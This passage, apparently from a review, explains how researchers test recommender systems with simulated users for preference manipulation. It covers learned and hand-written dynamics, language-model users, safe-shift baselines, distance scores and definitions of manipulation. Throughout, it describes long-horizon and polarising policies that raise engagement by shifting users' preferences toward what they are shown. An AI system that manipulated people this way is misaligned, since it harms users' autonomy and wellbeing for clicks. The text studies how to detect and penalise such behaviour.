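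The simulated users must always pick something from the slate. The researchers admit that this is unrealistic and suggest adding a "none of these" option. The omission may not matter much in a model with fixed preferences, but it can matter a great deal when choices change preferences.

### Unrealistic users as probes

Yao and colleagues argue that an unrealistic simulated user can still reveal something about a recommender. They point out that modelling people accurately is at least as hard as building a good recommender. A tester can instead give the simulated user a behaviour so simple that any pattern in the results which that behaviour doesn't explain must come from the recommender.

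One of their test users picks at random from each slate. Another favours items near the top, and a third favours or avoids items with some attribute, with a strength that the tester sets. They tried the random user on a large production recommender with millions of items, starting each run from one random item. The first item the user picked from the recommendations was on average 33.5 percentile points more popular than the starting item. After 50 steps, average popularity was around the 83rd percentile, about the same for popular and obscure starting items. Since this user has no preference for popular items, the recommender must have caused the rise. Extreme users are also useful for checking rare cases, such as whether a food recommender would encourage people who are prone to skipping meals for dessert, even if there are only a few of them.

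These test users have fixed preferences, so testers can only use them to measure exposure. But the argument also applies to users whose preferences change. A tester can give a simulated user a weakness, such as a tendency to become polarised, and check whether a recommender would exploit it, as Kasirzadeh and Evans did with their left-wing and right-wing users. The weakness only has to be plausible for this purpose. Forecasting how far real users' preferences would shift requires a roughly accurate model of how preferences change, which testers can obtain in several ways.

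### Hand-written dynamics

The simplest way is to write a rule for how preferences change. In the simulation program T-RECS, testers can switch on a rule that rotates the user's preference vector towards the chosen item's attribute vector after each choice. They can also write their own rules.

The user with preferences (0.8, 0.6) is about 37 degrees from pure football. Suppose each football video the user watches closes a tenth of the remaining angle. After ten videos the user is 13 degrees away, and with β at 4 the chance of choosing football from the balanced slate has risen from 69% to 95%. If each video closes only a hundredth of the angle, the chance rises to 76%. The result therefore depends heavily on this fraction, which the tester has to choose. A step in T-RECS also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of time, so a tester can't compare drift per step with drift per week without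 a further assumption.

The trigger for the change also matters. In T-RECS, users move towards items they have chosen, while in Krueger and colleagues' news service, an article only has to appear in the top position. Kasirzadeh and Evans's partisans move away from what they see. The T-RECS rule gives users little protection if they must always pick something, because a recommender can fill the slate with horror films and move anyone towards horror. With a "none of these" option, people who dislike horror would mostly decline, and the recommender would have much less power over them.

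Carroll and colleagues simulated user behaviour in their experiments with a more elaborate rule, adapted from economics, in which people drift towards preferences that are convenient to have. The user first forms an expectation of future slates that exaggerates the current one. The program does this by cubing each content type's share and rescaling the results to total 100%, so after a slate that is three-quarters football and one-quarter cookery, the user expects 96% football from then on. The user then tends to adopt preferences that would make the expected slates enjoyable, though the rule gives nine-tenths of the weight to the user's current preferences. Under this rule, the slate as a whole changes the user's preferences, whatever the user clicks on.

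In *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, an analysis carried out at Facebook, Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021) assume that people drift slightly towards recommended items they already like and away from the others. They show mathematically that, without outside intervention, there is no fixed point, meaning no state in which preferences stop changing, even if the drift is mild. In their simulations, the probability that a user likes an item heads towards 1 if the user was initially inclined to like it and towards 0 otherwise. This effect, which they call preference amplification, is stronger when the recommender sticks closely to its highest-scoring items and weaker when it picks more randomly.

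Any recommender that favours what people like will therefore cause amplification under such a rule. As in Krueger and colleagues' news service, the drift alone doesn't show that training rewards the recommender for causing it. The proof also assumes that nothing counteracts the amplification. Yao and colleagues cite research in which people became less satisfied with something the more often and more recently they had engaged with it, and a rule that included boredom could well lead to a mix of content.

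The main advantages of hand-written rules are that they need no data to run and give the tester the full control that the test for user tampering requires. Shared software also makes simulations easier to reproduce. Lucherini and colleagues surveyed 15 simulation studies and found that 12 used their own software. When they tried to reproduce two of the studies, they met often to work out what single sentences or phrases in the papers meant. A tester who wants simulated preferences to change as fast as real ones would need data, because that speed would have to be set from repeated measurements of real people.

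### Learning the dynamics from past choices

Carroll and colleagues keep the assumed choice model but learn the dynamics from logs. Training works like this:

1. Collect logs that record each slate a user saw and the item the user chose from it.
2. Give a neural network the slates and choices up to some point. It outputs a belief about the user's next preferences, meaning a probability for each part of the circle.
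3. Use the choice model to turn this belief into a probability for each item on the next slate.
4. Compare the prediction with what the user actually chose, and adjust the network so that it would have given that item a higher probability.

Suppose the network gives a 50% probability that the user is a football fan and a 50% probability that the user is a keen cook. A football fan would choose football from the next slate 90% of the time, and a keen cook would choose it 30% of the time. The predicted chance that the user chooses football is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%.

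The training data never includes users' preferences. But if people who have seen a lot of football go on to choose it more often from mixed slates, the network can only predict those choices well by shifting its estimate of their preferences towards football after such histories, so it learns how preferences change without anyone specifying the rules.

To forecast the effect of a new policy, the program starts from a user's real history. The network predicts a probability distribution over the user's next preferences, the new policy picks a slate, and the program draws the user's choice from the predicted probabilities. It then adds the slate and the choice to the history and repeats. Each run produces one possible future, and the forecast is the average of many runs. The program can also start from an empty history to simulate new users.

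As with any learned user model, the forecast for a single user may change simply because a longer history reveals more about that user. Averaging over a population helps to separate this from a real change in preferences. Suppose half of all users like football, half like cookery, and nobody ever changes. After ten choices, the network will be better at telling the two groups apart, but if its probabilities are accurate, they will still average 50% for each interest. If that average moves, some users' preferences must have changed.

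Earlier recommenders may also have changed the preferences of the users in the logs. Carroll and colleagues therefore train a second network to estimate a user's initial preferences from later choices. A third network then simulates how those preferences would have developed under a different policy. These simulations were generally less accurate than forecasts of future preferences, partly because the initial preferences are themselves estimates.

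The test used 10,000 histories of ten choices each, with 7,500 for training and the rest for checking. The choices came from simulated users who followed the rule from economics, so their true preferences were known. On the histories kept for checking, the network predicted preferences about as well as an exact calculation that used the true dynamics. It also forecast how preferences would drift under a purely random recommender, which had generated none of the training data, and the forecast was similar to the actual drift of 1,000 simulated users.

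The training data made the network easier to train than it would be in practice. In half of the histories, the recommender picked at random among slates that each concentrated on one type of content. In the other half, it showed an even mixture 80% of the time and one of the concentrated slates otherwise. The data therefore included users' responses to content that a commercial recommender might never show them. A platform has far more histories, but they come from recommenders designed to show people what they already like. To use the method, a platform would need logs that include the items people passed over. Those logs would also need to come from policies as varied as possible, ideally including some random slates, and outsiders seldom have access to such data.

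### Models that predict reactions directly

By 2026, researchers had trained much larger models on real logs. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* describes a language model with eight billion parameters, trained on 150-event histories selected from the records of 2.5 million users of a Chinese-language short-video platform. Given a history and a description of a new video, the model predicts whether the user will like, share, save, dislike or comment on it, and the text of any comment. It has no choice model or list of preferences, so the simulated user consists only of the history.

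On a test set with balanced labels, the model predicted these reactions with an average accuracy of 70.3%, compared with 67.2% for the same language model before this training. This is a modest gain in predicting the next reaction rather than a change in taste. The model takes only text as input, so it has no information about how a video looks or sounds.

A simulator without a choice model avoids an assumption that might be wrong, but it gives the tester no preferences to inspect. The tester could still look for preference shifts by having the model predict reactions to the same set of videos at several points in a simulated history, in effect offering the user the same choice repeatedly. The model can predict reactions to many videos from the same history without any of them affecting the user. The tester would again have to average over many users to distinguish changes in preferences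 from changes in the predictions due to better information about each user.

### Language models that play the user

Another option is to have a language model act as a particular person. In *SimUSER*, Bougie and Watanabe (2025) build each simulated user from a real person's ratings of films, books or games. Each simulated user has a persona consisting of an age, an occupation and scores from 1 to 3 on five personality traits. Since platforms rarely have such details, a language model reads a sample of 50 items from the person's history and writes five candidate personas. It then plays each candidate in turn, rating some items from the person's history and some from other people's. The program keeps the candidate whose ratings most clearly favor the person's own items. It also uses the person's average rating to set how picky the simulated user is, because language models otherwise tend to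 be too positive.

The user's memory starts with plain sentences about which items the person liked or disliked. Before each decision, the program retrieves relevant memories and information about similar items. In the film version, the user sees four films per page, decides which to watch and rates them. The user then moves to another page, clicks for details or leaves, depending on the satisfaction, tiredness and mood that the language model generates. Afterwards, the language model writes reflections on the session, which the program adds to the memory.

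The designers of this system don't specify how preferences change. The persona and the language model stay the same, so any change has to come from how the model responds to a longer memory. Bougie and Watanabe tested whether this would produce an exposure effect, in which people come to like what they see often. They had a recommender show 50 simulated users only action and horror films, and asked them to rate 500 randomly selected films after 5, 20 and 50 pages. Ratings for action and horror tended to rise, particularly after more than 20 pages (80 films), and ratings for very different genres tended to be lower.

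Users rated films the recommender hadn't picked for them, so the result isn't just a change in what they were shown. But Bougie and Watanabe present the results only as a heatmap and report no comparison group that saw an ordinary mix of films. With dozens of action and horror films in its memory, the language model may just have inferred that it was playing someone who likes them. Bougie and Watanabe also say the effect needs further validation on other datasets. The test is worth repeating with a comparison group and a stronger language model than GPT-4o-mini, their default.

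In the more recent *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) try to make simulated users more lifelike. They give each user a daily schedule, so that the user opens the app at a certain time and place, in a certain mood and with a certain budget. They also train a language model to explain why real people made the choices they did. Their simulated users predicted film ratings with about 10% less error than SimUSER's. On a shopping dataset, GPT-4o judged 84% of their steps consistent with their personas, compared with 29% for SimUSER. This consistency could make them less suitable for testing preference change, since a user trained to stay in character may resist changes that a real person would undergo.

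In *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) put simulated users on a mock film site with posters and gave them limited energy. Each action used some energy, more if the page was dull, and users left when they ran out. The test was run with three language models playing the users, and five recommenders ranked in the same order by click rate each time. But users clicked on 9% of randomly recommended films when GPT-4o-mini played them, 23% with GPT-4o and 29% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such users may be good enough to show which of two recommenders will get more clicks, but if changing the language model can triple the click rate, it could easily alter the size of a preference shift too.

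A few dozen ratings from a person are enough to write a persona for a user simulated by a language model. Records of how people's preferences changed are harder to find, and a tester would need them to check whether the simulated changes are realistic. Bougie and Watanabe, for example, compared SimUSER with 55 live experiments on food recommendations, but those experiments measured how many pages people visited, not whether their tastes had changed.

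## Scoring a preference shift and deciding whether it is manipulation

The size of a shift in a simulated user's preferences is poor evidence that the shift is a problem, because people's tastes also change without a recommender. *Constructive Alignment* collects findings on this from psychology. Novelty and social approval matter more in adolescence than later, and hunger changes how patient people are. People who pick one of two options often value it more afterwards, especially if their preference was weak to begin with, and this would happen on any platform that offers a choice.

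Some changes in preference are also welcome, so *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) rejects an earlier paper's view that any significant change is manipulation. A usable score has to compare the measured shift with one the tester has reason to think harmless, and choosing that comparison is most of the difficulty.

### Choosing a baseline

Carroll and colleagues (2022) call such harmless changes "safe shifts." They don't claim to know what a good change looks like, so the tester lists some changes that seem unlikely to do harm, then flags any policy that shifts users' preferences in ways far from those on the list. Nobody can list every harmless change, so the method will also flag some safe policies. A flag is therefore only a reason to look more closely.

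The crudest safe shift is no shift, which makes the user's initial preferences the baseline at every step. Carroll and colleagues also propose the natural preference shift, which is how a user's preferences would have developed without a recommender steering them. Ideally, this baseline would come from a user who could take in everything on the platform and had full control over their tastes. No such person exists, so Carroll and colleagues instead simulate a user who gets random recommendations. These recommendations still affect the user, but they aren't based on any information about the user.

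The right baseline depends on the setting. *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing educational software with a human tutor, who also changes what pupils want. The paper measures the gap between a person's expected preferences under the policy and under the baseline, and limits both the gap at any step and the total. A tester who applies this measure to a population average could miss large changes in individuals. Suppose opinions run from −1 to 1, and a recommender moves half of its moderate users to −1 and the other half to 1. The average opinion stays at 0, so the gap is zero.

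It also matters whether a shift lasts. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) draws on the theory of hedonic adaptation, according to which people return to a baseline opinion some time after a temporary change. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) gives a model of this. A user who always clicks on what the platform recommends ends up at

η × original opinion + (1 − η) × opinion in the recommendations

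where η is the weight that the original opinion keeps. If the user starts at −1, the recommendations are all at 1 and η is 0.6, the user ends up at −0.2. A user who follows a different rule, and eventually stops using the platform, goes back to −1. A tester can check for this in a simulation by switching to random recommendations after the policy under test has finished, and measuring how much of the shift remains.

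### Measuring the distance

Carroll and colleagues measure the distance between a policy's effect and a safe shift through the items that users choose. They value each chosen item twice, once by the preferences the user has at that moment and once by the preferences the user would have had under the safe shift, and add up the differences:

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · sₜ]

Here xₜ is the item the user picks at step *t*, uₜ is the user's preferences at that step, sₜ is the safe preferences, and E is the average over many runs. The distance is large when users like choices they would not have liked if their preferences had developed safely.

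Carroll and colleagues test this on their circle of preferences, where users start near 130 degrees. Users are drawn towards the two points at which they choose most consistently, 80 and 270 degrees, and the pull is stronger at 270. Under random recommendations, users drift towards 80 degrees, but the long-horizon policy moves them towards 270.

A video at 270 degrees is worth 1 to a user whose preferences have reached 270 degrees. The same video is worth cos 140° = −0.77 under the user's initial preferences, at 130 degrees, and −0.98 under the preferences the user would have drifted to naturally, at 80 degrees. Choosing this video therefore adds 1.77 to the distance from the initial preferences and 1.98 to the distance from the natural ones.

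The table gives the totals that Carroll and colleagues calculated from the simulated users' true preferences, averaged over 1,000 runs. The distances are calculated from those totals.

| Policy | Value by current preferences (engagement) | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Distance from initial | Distance from natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 7.57 | 8.58 |
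| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 2.59 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | −0.93 | 0.71 |

A platform that looked only at engagement would choose the unpenalised long-horizon policy. But everything users chose under that policy was worth about zero by their initial preferences, and its value was negative by their natural preferences. The policy gets its score of 7.49 by shifting users' preferences towards what it shows them.

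The myopic policy's distance of 3.72 is about half as large but still substantial. Since a myopic policy has no incentive to shift preferences, a large distance alone doesn't establish user tampering.

Despite its name, this distance can be negative, as it is for the penalised long-horizon policy, whose recommendations suited users' old tastes better than their current ones. It can also be zero after a large shift. If a user's preferences move from 100 to 160 degrees and the user picks an item at 130, the item is 30 degrees from both and so has the same value under the old and new preferences. Carroll and colleagues say that other measures could easily replace theirs. In a simulation, it would be sensible to also report the plain angle between the two sets of preferences.

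### Training against the distance

The penalised policies in the table come from adding the distances to the training objective:

engagement − *a* × (distance from initial) − *b* × (distance from natural)

Each distance is engagement minus the value under another set of preferences, so the objective reduces to a weighted sum of the table's first three columns of numbers. Carroll and colleagues weight the three equally by setting *a* and *b* to one-third. They describe this as hedging their bets about how much to penalize a preference shift, since ordinary training implicitly sets the penalty to zero.

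On this sum, the penalised long-horizon policy scores 16.05 and the unpenalised one 6.33. It would be surprising if it didn't win, because its training maximised that very sum. A better check is to ask how far the result depends on the equal weights. If the initial and natural preferences each count for a fraction *w* as much as the current ones, the two policies tie when

7.49 − 1.17*w* = 5.28 + 10.78*w*

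which gives a *w* of about 0.18. Anyone who gives the user's other possible preferences at least a fifth of the weight of the current ones should therefore prefer the penalised policy.

The penalty lowers engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight drop, but it is 30%, much larger than the gain in watch time that Kuaishou reported. Compared with the myopic policy, which is closer to what platforms have traditionally used, the loss is only about 8%. These percentages would not carry over to a real platform, because the researchers deliberately built a simulation in which a long-horizon policy would benefit from manipulation. The penalised myopic policy does better than the unpenalised one by all three sets of preferences, engagement included, although Carroll and colleagues call its behaviour somewhat arbitrary because it optimises the penalised score one step at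 a time.

### Algorithmic drift

A tester who can't estimate preferences can score what people consume instead. *Algorithmic Drift* (Coppolillo, Mungari and colleagues, 2024) proposes two such scores, and the 2025 journal version applies them to real-world datasets as well as synthetic ones. Both scores require someone to label the items. In the 2024 experiments, half the items are labelled "neutral" and half "harmful", a broad label that could cover violence, misinformation or hate speech. The 2,000 simulated users are classed as non-radicalised if up to 20% of their history is harmful, radicalised if at least 80% is, and semi-radicalised in between.

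The simpler score, Delta Target Consumption, is a difference between two shares:

harmful share of (history + simulated choices) − harmful share of history

Suppose a user's history has 20 items, two of them harmful, and the user then makes 100 simulated choices, 40 of them harmful. The harmful share rises from 10% to 35%, so the score is 25 percentage points. For a user with a history of 500 items, 50 of them harmful, the same 100 choices raise the share from 10% to 15%. Testers should compare only users whose histories are of similar length, or leave the history out of the first share.

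The other score, the Algorithmic Drift Score, uses the order of the choices. (Its initials are the same as those of auto-induced distributional shift, but the two have nothing else in common.) The program simulates 100 choices for each user, 50 times over, and counts how often the user goes from any one item to any other. These counts become the probabilities for a random walk from item to item. Writing H for harmful, N for neutral and P(N→H) for the chance that a walk starting on a neutral item ends on a harmful one, the score is

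P(H→H) × P(N→H) − P(N→N) × P(H→N)

It runs from −1, for a user whose walks always end on neutral items, to 1, for a user whose walks always end on harmful ones. Since every walk ends on one or the other, the formula simplifies to

P(H→H) + P(N→H) − 1

If a user's walks end on harmful items 30% of the time from a harmful start and 10% of the time from a neutral one, the score is −0.6.

Coppolillo and colleagues intend the score to capture whether a user comes across harmful content and then stays with it, but the simplified formula shows that it does so only partly. A user who never leaves their starting category has probabilities of 1 and 0, and a user who moves freely between the two categories has 0.5 and 0.5, but both score 0. A score of 0 would also mean a lot of drift for a non-radicalised user, who would normally be near −1, although the paper suggests at one point that 0 means nothing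 has changed. The tester needs to know what the same user would score without a recommender. Coppolillo and colleagues estimate this with an "organic" model, in which users pick from the whole catalogue by their own tastes, with imperfect knowledge of the items.

Their recommender suggests items that similar users have chosen. With 90% of users semi-radicalised and 5% at each extreme, both scores showed clear drift compared with the organic model. With a third of users in each group, they showed practically none. Coppolillo and colleagues had expected this, because semi-radicalised users share interests with both extremes and so link them for the recommender. Drift was also greater when users ignored the recommended list less often, and when they chose more by the recommender's ranking and less by their own tastes.

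When some of the users' choices were random, non-radicalised users consumed slightly more harmful content, which raised Delta Target Consumption but left the Algorithmic Drift Score unchanged. Coppolillo and colleagues take this to mean that the Algorithmic Drift Score responds to lasting changes and not to stray clicks. The test was very mild, though. Users ignored the recommendations 10% of the time, and at most a tenth of those choices were random, so at most 1% of all choices were random.

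The users' tastes never change in this simulation, although the paper describes its results as drift in preferences. Users consume different things because the recommender offers them different things and they partly follow its recommendations. Both scores therefore measure changes in what users are shown and what they consume as a result, whereas Carroll and colleagues' distance measures a change in what users want. The two scores have the advantage of not requiring a model of preferences, and anyone with labelled logs can calculate Delta Target Consumption for real people.

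### What separates manipulation from influence

Even a perfect measure of preference shift would not show whether the shift was manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues find that definitions of manipulation by AI draw on four considerations: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They don't settle on their own definition, because including or omitting any of the four causes problems.

An *incentive* to influence people, in the sense used in the unit tests, is neither necessary nor sufficient for influence. An untrained system making random recommendations could by chance do everything a manipulator would, though this is very unlikely. Carroll, Chan and colleagues still expect incentives to account for much of the manipulation that systems learn in practice. They think it plausible that incentives have already led recommenders to promote angry posts and clickbait, and they note that companies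 have had to lower the ranking of such content manually.

*Intent* is meant to exclude accidents, such as a recommender showing someone a harmful video once while trying things out at random. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say a system intends an effect if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. This definition makes no claim about consciousness, and it doesn't excuse the designers. There is no agreed way to measure intent, but one approach they discuss is to ask whether the system would have adopted a different policy if its actions had affected the world differently. The retraining test for user tampering would show this.

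*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues use it to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, which people know about and accept, and coercion, which they know about but don't accept. But it isn't clear what people have to know. Most TikTok users are presumably aware that software picks their videos, but few could describe how it learned to, and its engineers may not know what strategy it has found. Asking people whether the feed has changed them is also unreliable, because the wording makes them more likely to say yes.

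Carroll, Chan and colleagues use a definition of *harm* from recent work, in which an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. This raises the baseline problem again, because an evaluator has to judge what would have happened without the action and which outcome is better. Some researchers avoid this by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. On that view, a program that picks maths exercises to improve pupils' understanding is manipulating them, even though it can't do its job without influencing them.

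Later papers have mostly combined these elements in different ways. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses incentive, intent and covertness to interpret the Act's phrase "purposefully manipulative" techniques, but warns that covertness is a proxy and can mislead. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which is about chatbots, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a person's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from them, and uses belief shift as a measurable sign of it. Belief shifts are easier to interpret in that setting than on a social media platform because the experimenters give the chatbot its hidden objective, so they know which way manipulation should shift a person's beliefs. Someone testing a recommender usually has to work out that direction too.

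User tampering, in these terms, involves incentive and intent but doesn't require covertness or harm. A person might ask a recommender to get them interested in mathematics, and a system that did so to earn more clicks would be tampering with a willing user. Distance from a safe shift is at best a rough indicator of harm. Simulated users can't be used to test for covertness, because the idea of awareness doesn't apply to a program that picks items by a formula. A tester who has found tampering and a large distance from every plausible baseline has a strong case that the policy would manipulate people, but needs real users to find out whether they would notice.

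### Objections to the baselines

The most obvious objection is that a random feed isn't neutral. It reflects the catalogue, so if 60% of a platform's videos are about football, a random feed is 60% football. Creators may have made those videos because an earlier recommender promoted football videos. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, random recommendations move users from 130 degrees towards 80, but there is no reason to consider 80 degrees better. Carroll, Chan and colleagues ask what a tester should conclude if people's natural shifts would make them more polarised. They also note that "no recommender" could mean other things, such as a reverse-chronological feed, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all.

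The random feed is still useful because it doesn't respond to the user. Comparing a policy with it shows how much the policy's targeting adds, even if the random feed has effects of its own. A tester can also repeat the comparison with other baselines to see whether the policies keep the same order. They do in the table above, where the unpenalised long-horizon policy is furthest from both the initial and the natural preferences, followed by the myopic policy and then the two penalised ones. If the order had changed with the baseline, the result would have been much weaker, and a report that used only the random baseline would have hidden the problem.

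Penalising preference change might also freeze people's tastes. Carroll and colleagues (2024) show how this can happen when a system scores everything by a person's initial preferences, an effect they call reward lock-in. In one of their examples, Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training starts, so the highest-scoring policy is to show him conspiracy content for ever. In another, a therapy chatbot has learned what its user, Charlie, wanted at the outset. If he approved of his unhealthy habits of thought, the chatbot would go on encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

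Carroll and colleagues anticipated this problem in their 2022 paper. They don't want a system that tries to keep preferences static, which is one reason they add natural shifts and current engagement to the objective. This only partly answers the objection, because two-thirds of the weight in their objective still goes to preferences that the user may no longer have. The resulting policy serves people's former tastes better than their present ones, as the distance of −0.93 shows. *Constructive Alignment* seems to offer a better answer, since it lets a system change people freely within limits. But somebody has to set those limits, and according to the paper, a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing preferences involve something like addiction or violence.

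The hardest objection to answer is that no baseline can settle which version of a person should judge the outcome. Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. It is unclear whether the assistant should follow her earlier request or her later one. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Bob's case is ambiguous in this sense because he would never want to see conspiracy content if he disliked it but would always want to see it if he came to believe in it.

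Most readers will side with the original Bob, but many would side with the later Bob if the content were difficult music that he hates at first and later loves. Carroll and colleagues point out that the rewards could be exactly the same in both stories. A tester therefore can't tell from the mathematics alone whose judgement to trust. They compare eight ways of choosing, and find that each either allows influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that in many situations the system should do nothing.

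*Constructive Alignment* proposes asking whether people endorse what happened afterwards, judging by the preferences they end up with. The music would pass this test, but so would the conspiracy theories, because Bob ends up glad that he found them. The paper therefore combines endorsement with limits on influence and a rule against making people's factual beliefs less accurate. That rule would at least distinguish the conspiracy theories from the music.

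Some cases are clear, however. In Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulation, the long-horizon policy scores high only under the preferences it produced. Under both the initial and the natural preferences, it scores lower than any of the other three policies. Testers can show such agreement by reporting a policy's value under each set of preferences separately, as the table does, instead of adding the values up. Where the results conflict, testers should say so and leave open which set of preferences should decide. Carroll and colleagues (2024) are cautiously optimistic for a similar reason, which is that people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of which self to serve.

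A platform can also ask its real users what they want. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, have its recommender take the answer into account, and later ask whether they approve of any change. If people wanted a change beforehand and still approve of it afterwards, it is much harder to call it manipulation. But a company that earns more the longer people stay has a reason not to ask, or to ignore people who say they want to spend less time there.

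## How simulated-user results go wrong and how to check them

The reliability of a measured preference shift depends on the quality of the simulated users. Most faults in a simulation aren't visible in its main result. A careful reader can spot some of them in the paper, and a tester can find most of the others with a few extra runs.

### Results built into the simulation

A result is circular if a researcher programs simulated users to like whatever they see and then finds that a recommender changes their preferences. Such a result provides no evidence about real people. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this about their news service, and Carroll and colleagues warn that a long-horizon policy won't act on its incentive to manipulate in every real setting, even though it does in their simulation. A reader should suspect circularity whenever the description of the users is enough to predict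 the result.

Circularity isn't always a fault, but it becomes one when someone quotes a simulation result as a forecast. *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) contrasts two uses of simulation. In the 1950s, the US Army Corps of Engineers built a working model of San Francisco Bay, calibrated it with measurements from the bay, and used it to forecast what a proposed dam would do. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation resembles no real city, but it shows that one simple preference among residents is enough to segregate a neighbourhood. Most simulations of preference manipulation are like Schelling's. They can show that a training method would exploit a certain weakness if users had it. *Studying the societal impact of recommender systems using simulation* (Lucherini, Sun and colleagues) describes a simulation result as "a statement about a model and not a real platform".

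A tester can check for circularity by varying how simulated users' preferences change and reporting where the effect disappears. Krueger and colleagues did this by varying how fast interests and loyalty changed in their news service. Their result required interests to change more slowly than loyalty. They conjecture that this is because a change in interests forces the recommender to relearn its predictions.

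For Kasirzadeh and Evans's polarising recommender, a reader can calculate the boundary by hand. Showing the strong-left user one right-wing post costs 0.3 clicks. If it raises the chance of a click on left-wing posts by a fraction *g*, it adds 0.4*g* clicks for each later post. In an episode of *N* posts, the first detour pays only if

0.4 × *g* × (*N* − 1) > 0.3

*g* has to exceed 2.6% with 30 posts, 0.76% with 100 posts, and 0.075% with 1,000 posts. These thresholds are more useful than just knowing that the recommender polarised users at an average of 5.5%, because anyone who later measures the effect in real people can check whether it exceeds the relevant threshold.

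### Results that depend on the measure

Winecoff and colleagues looked at four simulation studies of filter bubbles, in which people see an ever narrower range of content. Two studies attributed the narrowing to the recommender. The other two attributed it to users' own behaviour, and one of these found that recommendations could prevent it. But some of the studies measured whether each person's choices became narrower, while others measured whether different people's choices became more alike. These effects need separate measures, because a recommender that introduces everyone to the same new band broadens each person's listening while making listeners more similar.

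A small difference in a definition can reverse a result. Winecoff and colleagues tried to reproduce a 2018 simulation by Chaney and colleagues. The simulation pairs each user with the most similar other user, measures how much the two have consumed in common, and compares each recommender with an ideal one that knows everyone's true tastes. The original study paired users by the recommender's current estimate of their tastes, and found that every recommender made users more alike than the ideal one did. When the replication at first paired users by their true tastes instead, two of the recommenders made users less alike than the ideal one did. Both definitions are reasonable, and the two versions differed by only one line of code out of hundreds.

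The choice of comparison matters as much. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulated shoppers who sometimes follow a recommender and otherwise choose for themselves, and reported that the feedback loop makes each shopper's purchases more diverse. Four months later, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) used a nearly identical simulator and called such increases illusory. Shoppers who followed the recommender more often ended up with more diverse purchases, but at any fixed rate of following it, diversity fell over time.

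"Illusory" seems too strong. Comparing shoppers who follow the recommender at different rates shows what the recommender adds, but the fall in diversity over time may have another cause. When these shoppers choose for themselves, 40% of their options are things they have already bought often, so their purchases might narrow even without a recommender. The 2026 paper also finds that the rate mainly affects the level of diversity, not its path over time. A test for preference change needs to compare the same users over time and also compare the results with the same period under a baseline policy.

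### Learned users that understate the shift

A tester who learns the dynamics from logs doesn't have to invent them, but the learned user will contain errors. Carroll and colleagues could measure these errors because the users in their experiment were simulated. They scored each policy twice, once by the users' true preferences and once by the learned model's estimates of them. They also trained some policies on the true users and others on the learned ones. The total score in the table below is the sum of the values by current, initial and natural preferences, and higher is better.

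| Long-horizon policy | True distance from initial | Estimated distance | True total score | Estimated total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised, trained on true users | 7.57 | 4.30 | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Unpenalised, trained on learned users | 7.64 | 7.29 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalised, trained on true users | −0.93 | −0.15 | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Penalised, trained on learned users | −0.13 | 0.84 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

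For the unpenalised policy trained on true users, the learned model understated the distance from initial preferences by 43%. It understated the distance from natural preferences even more, giving 3.53 instead of 8.58. It estimated the distance from initial preferences much more accurately for the unpenalised policy trained on learned users. A likely reason is that a policy trained on learned users can exploit only the weaknesses in the learned model, while one trained on true users can find others. If so, tests with learned users may also understate the preference shifts caused by recommenders on live platforms, because those recommenders learn from real people.

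The learned model still ranked both penalised policies above both unpenalised ones. Rankings are safer than magnitudes because errors swap two policies only if they favour the worse one by more than the true gap. The two policies trained on true users are 9.72 points apart. The learned model scored the unpenalised one 2.58 too high and the penalised one 1.18 too low, which narrowed the gap to 5.96 but kept the order. The two penalised policies are only 0.53 apart. The model scored the better one 1.18 too low and the other 0.37 too low, and this difference of 0.81 was enough to swap them. Carroll and colleagues say that the relative orderings stay the same, which is true when comparing penalised with unpenalised policies but not when ranking all four.

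A tester should trust a ranking only where the gaps are clearly larger than the simulator's errors. One way to estimate those errors is to generate logs from artificial users with known preferences, train the model on them, and measure how far off its scores are.

Rankings from simulated users become less reliable when the systems are very different or closely matched. In *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems*, Bernard and Balog (2025) tested nine systems that recommend films in conversation. They ranked the systems by how satisfied real people were, then by how many recommendations simulated users accepted per turn. The correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.366 when a language model played the user and 0.143 for an older, partly rule-based simulator.

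In Bernard and Balog's published scores, the language-model user put 24 of 35 untied pairs of systems in the right order, but 15 of those 24 pairs included one of the two ChatCRS systems, which people liked best by a wide margin. Among the other seven systems, it got 9 of 20 pairs right, no better than chance. It also got only two of the four pairs that shared an architecture right, although it missed the other two by just 0.002. This is weak support for Bernard and Balog's suggestion that simulation is good enough for comparing versions of one system.

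### Wrong choice models

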